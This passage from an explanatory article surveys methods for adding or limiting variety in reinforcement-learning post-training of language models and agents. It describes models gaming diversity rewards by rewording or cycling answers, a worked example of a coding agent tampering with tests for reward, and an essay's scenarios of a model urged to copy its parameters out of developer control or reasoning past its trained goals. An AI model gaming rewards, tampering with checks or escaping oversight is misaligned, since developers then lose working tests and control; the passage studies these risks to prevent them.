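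Another way to reward rarity is to count final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives a bonus of 1/√N to an answer that the model has produced N times for the same question. The bonus alone helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more than four times.

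Song and colleagues also tried penalising repeated answers within a group. In groups of eight, this raised the average number of distinct answers on unsolved questions from 4.81 to 5.39, but left it at 2.28 on solved ones. The penalty suits the search for a first solution, but it doesn't protect different approaches that reach the same answer, such as the eight solutions to the quadratic problem, which all give 2. If weighted too heavily, it could even discourage a correct answer for being common.

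### Variation that adds no options

A model can earn a diversity reward by changing whatever the reward measures. Suppose the model rewords one of the completing-the-square solutions in the group of eight so heavily that the classifier treats it as new. That solution earns the full reward of 1, like the symmetry solution, and both get a rating of +0.54. The other six get −0.18. Rewording is usually easier than finding another method, so training may produce more rewording.

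When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other attempt, the model often earned the diversity reward in mathematics by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was. Average pass@1 fell to 22.5 percent, below the 23.4 percent for GRPO with no diversity reward.

When rewards are based on final answers, a model could earn them by attaching a rare answer to its usual reasoning. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the bonus trains only the reasoning. They also note that a model could get the bonus for rarely seen answers by giving the same rare answer eight times, and avoid the penalty for repetition by cycling through the same eight wrong answers.

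*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring entropy, the share of unique word sequences and the spread of rewards, and treating a fall in all three as a sign of collapse. This would miss a model that keeps rewording the same approaches, because the first two measures can rise when that happens. A better check is to have a judge that played no part in training count the different approaches.

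### Exploration by agents

For agents, different text often leads to the same action. When an agent operates a phone, sampling at a higher temperature may only make it tap different points on the same button. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent write a short strategy before each action, sampling the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one. During training, they also show the agent strategies from earlier attempts and instruct it to criticise the failed ones and try something else.

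In one phone task, the agent had to change a file's extension from .md to .txt, which can only be done through a drop-down menu. Ordinary sampling kept producing taps around the file name, while the samples that started from different strategies included a tap on the menu.

The largest claim concerns coding. The original model solved 69 percent of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the best comparison model succeeded 64 percent of the time. The model trained with strategies succeeded 73 percent of the time, so it could solve some problems that the original model never had. But the original model's attempts were independent, while the training attempts could build on earlier failures, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

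The gains carried over to new tasks. The trained agent solved 29.2 percent of unseen coding problems on the first attempt, compared with 22.0 percent for GRPO and 13.5 percent for the original model. On unseen phone tasks it succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.9 percent for GRPO, although there were only 30 tasks. The method hardly helped a model with 600 million parameters, which may have been too weak to come up with useful strategies. Writing a strategy at every step also makes the agent slower.

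In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the developer choose which differences between runs to reward. The developer describes each run with a few numbers, such as how often the agent visits each location, and training gives a larger bonus to runs whose numbers are far from those of the other runs in their group. The bonus has to vary between runs because training subtracts the group's average, which would cancel a bonus that every run received equally.

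The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The success rate was 91.6 percent with ordinary training and between 86.8 and 91.6 percent with the four versions of the diversity reward. When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the agent with ordinary training took the same route in seven of eight runs. The agent rewarded for varied locations used three routes and succeeded every time.

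| Condition | Ordinary training | Rewarded for varied locations |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| User forbids some locations | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Locations become unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The table covers tasks that Fu and colleagues had confirmed could be solved in another way. The comparison comes close to isolating the value of breadth, because the two agents started from the same model, had the same training budget and did about equally well on unchanged tasks. The broader agent did better when the usual route was blocked. However, the reward encouraged the same kind of variety that the test required, so the result doesn't show that the broader agent would cope better with, say, a broken tool.

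The main danger is that an agent earns diversity credit by wandering, since that credit doesn't depend on success. Fu and colleagues found that the average length of successful runs went from 9.2 steps to 9.7 with a moderate diversity weight and to 8.1 with a larger one, so wandering doesn't seem to explain the result.

### Getting more variety from a finished model

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make a finished model's answers more varied. After the reward step in the four-approach example, symmetry had a probability of 0.004. If one token decides the approach, a temperature of 2 raises that to about 0.042. The same temperature also affects every later token. Suppose a solution has 100 more tokens, and at a temperature of 1 each has a 0.1 percent chance of being a fatal mistake. The model then completes about 90 percent of its solutions. At a temperature of 2, the chance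 rises to about 3 percent per token, and the model completes only about 4 percent.

One way around this is to raise the temperature only while the model chooses its approach. Szot and colleagues tested combinations of temperatures on a coding model before any training and got the best pass@16 with a high temperature for the strategy and a lower one for the rest.

In Verbalized Sampling, a method from the team that measured typicality bias, the user asks a model for several answers in one response. In the example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that nearly always tells the same joke when asked for one may still be able to list others.

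Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8 percent of the valid answers under the plain request and 84.3 percent when also asked for probabilities. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 88.6 and 89.8 percent, respectively. With the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and its matching plain version, asking for probabilities made almost no difference for GPT-4o but raised Llama's coverage from 72.0 to 79.2 percent.

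Neither comparison involves asking for one answer at a time, so they don't contradict the claim that Verbalized Sampling adds variety over ordinary use. A long list takes more tokens and may include weak answers added to fill it. The probabilities the model states may not match how often it would give each answer. If the program always picks the answer with the highest stated probability, most of the variety disappears.

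Developers who still have an earlier checkpoint can also mix in some of its weights, as Zhou and Li did for the number puzzle.

### Making an unwanted option improbable

Developers sometimes want a model to have fewer options. A KL penalty can discourage behaviour that was rare in a trusted reference model, but it has to be strong enough to offset the extra reward the behaviour earns. Suppose a coding agent can earn a reward 1 higher by tampering with the tests than by doing anything else, and the reference model tampers once in a million attempts. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has odds of tampering exp(1/β) times the reference model's, where β is the penalty's coefficient.

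| Penalty weight β | Probability of tampering at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 in a million |
| 0.1 | about 2 percent |
| 0.05 | 99.8 percent |

With the weakest penalty, the agent almost always tampers, even though the reference almost never did. A strong penalty prevents this but also limits useful learning. Gai and colleagues say the penalty is meant to retain what the model learned in pretraining, which is a different aim from ruling out dangerous behaviour. Removing the tool or permission an agent would need for such behaviour is a more certain way to prevent it.

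Even a strong penalty does not remove the ability. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, a few updates made narrowed models follow requests for the opposite value again. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can run such updates, so refusals that rely only on making a response improbable offer weak protection for open-weight models.

### Removing the knowledge an option needs

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data aims to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The reasoning is that someone tampering with a filtered model has to teach it the missing subject, whereas a model trained to refuse already knows the subject and only has to be made to use it. Filtering reduces execution, the chance that the model could finish a dangerous task, while refusal training reduces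 access, the chance that it starts one.

Filters miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. Suppose 1 percent of a billion documents are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly removes 2 percent of the rest. It would remove 9.5 million dangerous documents and nearly 20 million harmless ones, and leave 500,000 dangerous ones behind. The harmless losses would probably fall mostly on related subjects, such as ordinary biology if the target is biological weapons. A developer who discovers a mistake after pretraining may have to repeat an expensive training run.

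Filtering also doesn't control what information a model receives after training. A search tool or a user's document can supply the missing facts, and a capable model may infer some of them. To test a filtered model, researchers should ask for the dangerous material directly, supply the first steps, provide relevant documents, and measure how much further training it takes to restore the ability. They should also test accuracy on related harmless subjects to see how much useful knowledge the filter removed.

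Measuring diversity on ordinary prompts can't replace these tests. A model that gives the same answer each time it is asked an ordinary question may still give dangerous instructions when someone words a request unusually, because each prompt has its own option set. Testing direct requests for harmful content gives better evidence, but a model that gives no harmful answer in 1,000 samples could still give as many as 3,000 in a million similar requests.

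### Training on a wider range of decisions

A model can also behave safely in the situations it was trained on but badly in others. The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on decisions from a wider range of situations while keeping the range of acceptable responses narrow. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

The author, who used to work on object recognition, compares this to a network that learned to recognise forks from metal ones with three to five tines and may fail on a wooden one with two. Similarly, learning to be helpful and harmless in small chatbot tasks may not prepare a model for decisions about power. The essay suggests adding training scenarios in which a user argues that the model should copy its parameters out of its developer's control, an argument leads the model to reinterpret its goals,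 or the model realises it could steer the world in ways most people would like. Developers would also vary the details of each scenario so that the model doesn't tie the lesson to one wording. A small share of such examples might add little to the cost of training.

The essay warns that training a model on conclusions about its goals could backfire. Suppose developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason well, then finish by training it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. A strong reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. The training could then give developers false confidence, since the model would pass tests that resemble its training. According to the essay, the method would probably help more if the rest of the training supported the same conclusions. The essay presents no experiments and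 notes that little existing work tests the idea on alignment directly.

### Choosing by task

How much variety helps depends on how many good answers a task has. Gai and colleagues trained on four tasks with a general entropy bonus, which encourages variety in both right and wrong attempts.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 1.5 | −9.0% |
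| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a general threshold, and they also differ in other ways. But the pattern makes sense, because when a task has few correct solutions, most of the added variety is mistakes.

If a task has one right answer and one acceptable way to reach it, such as copying a date from an invoice, developers can let training narrow the model's options and use a low temperature. If the answer is fixed but the method may have to change, they should preserve several correct methods by training on varied worked solutions or using a bonus that applies only to correct attempts. A general entropy bonus is a poor choice for this.

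For tasks with many right answers, such as recommendations, stories and advice, the easiest way to get more variety from a model is to ask it for a list, which needs no retraining. This doesn't help when users each ask for one answer and all get the same one. To vary answers across users, a developer needs either a program that picks from the list or training that rewards distinct good answers. Either way, people should check that the extra answers are worth having.

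Open exploration makes sense when a checker can recognise a rare success, as in coding or a search for new solutions. Of the two rewards that Song and colleagues tested, the bonus for rarely seen answers helped the model solve more questions during training, while the penalty for repetition kept more variety in the finished model. The penalty is therefore more useful to someone who plans to sample the model many times. For agents, a developer who knows what is likely to go wrong, such as a blocked route, can directly reward variety that helps with that problem. Otherwise, having the model explore different written strategies requires fewer assumptions, provided that it is capable enough to write good ones.
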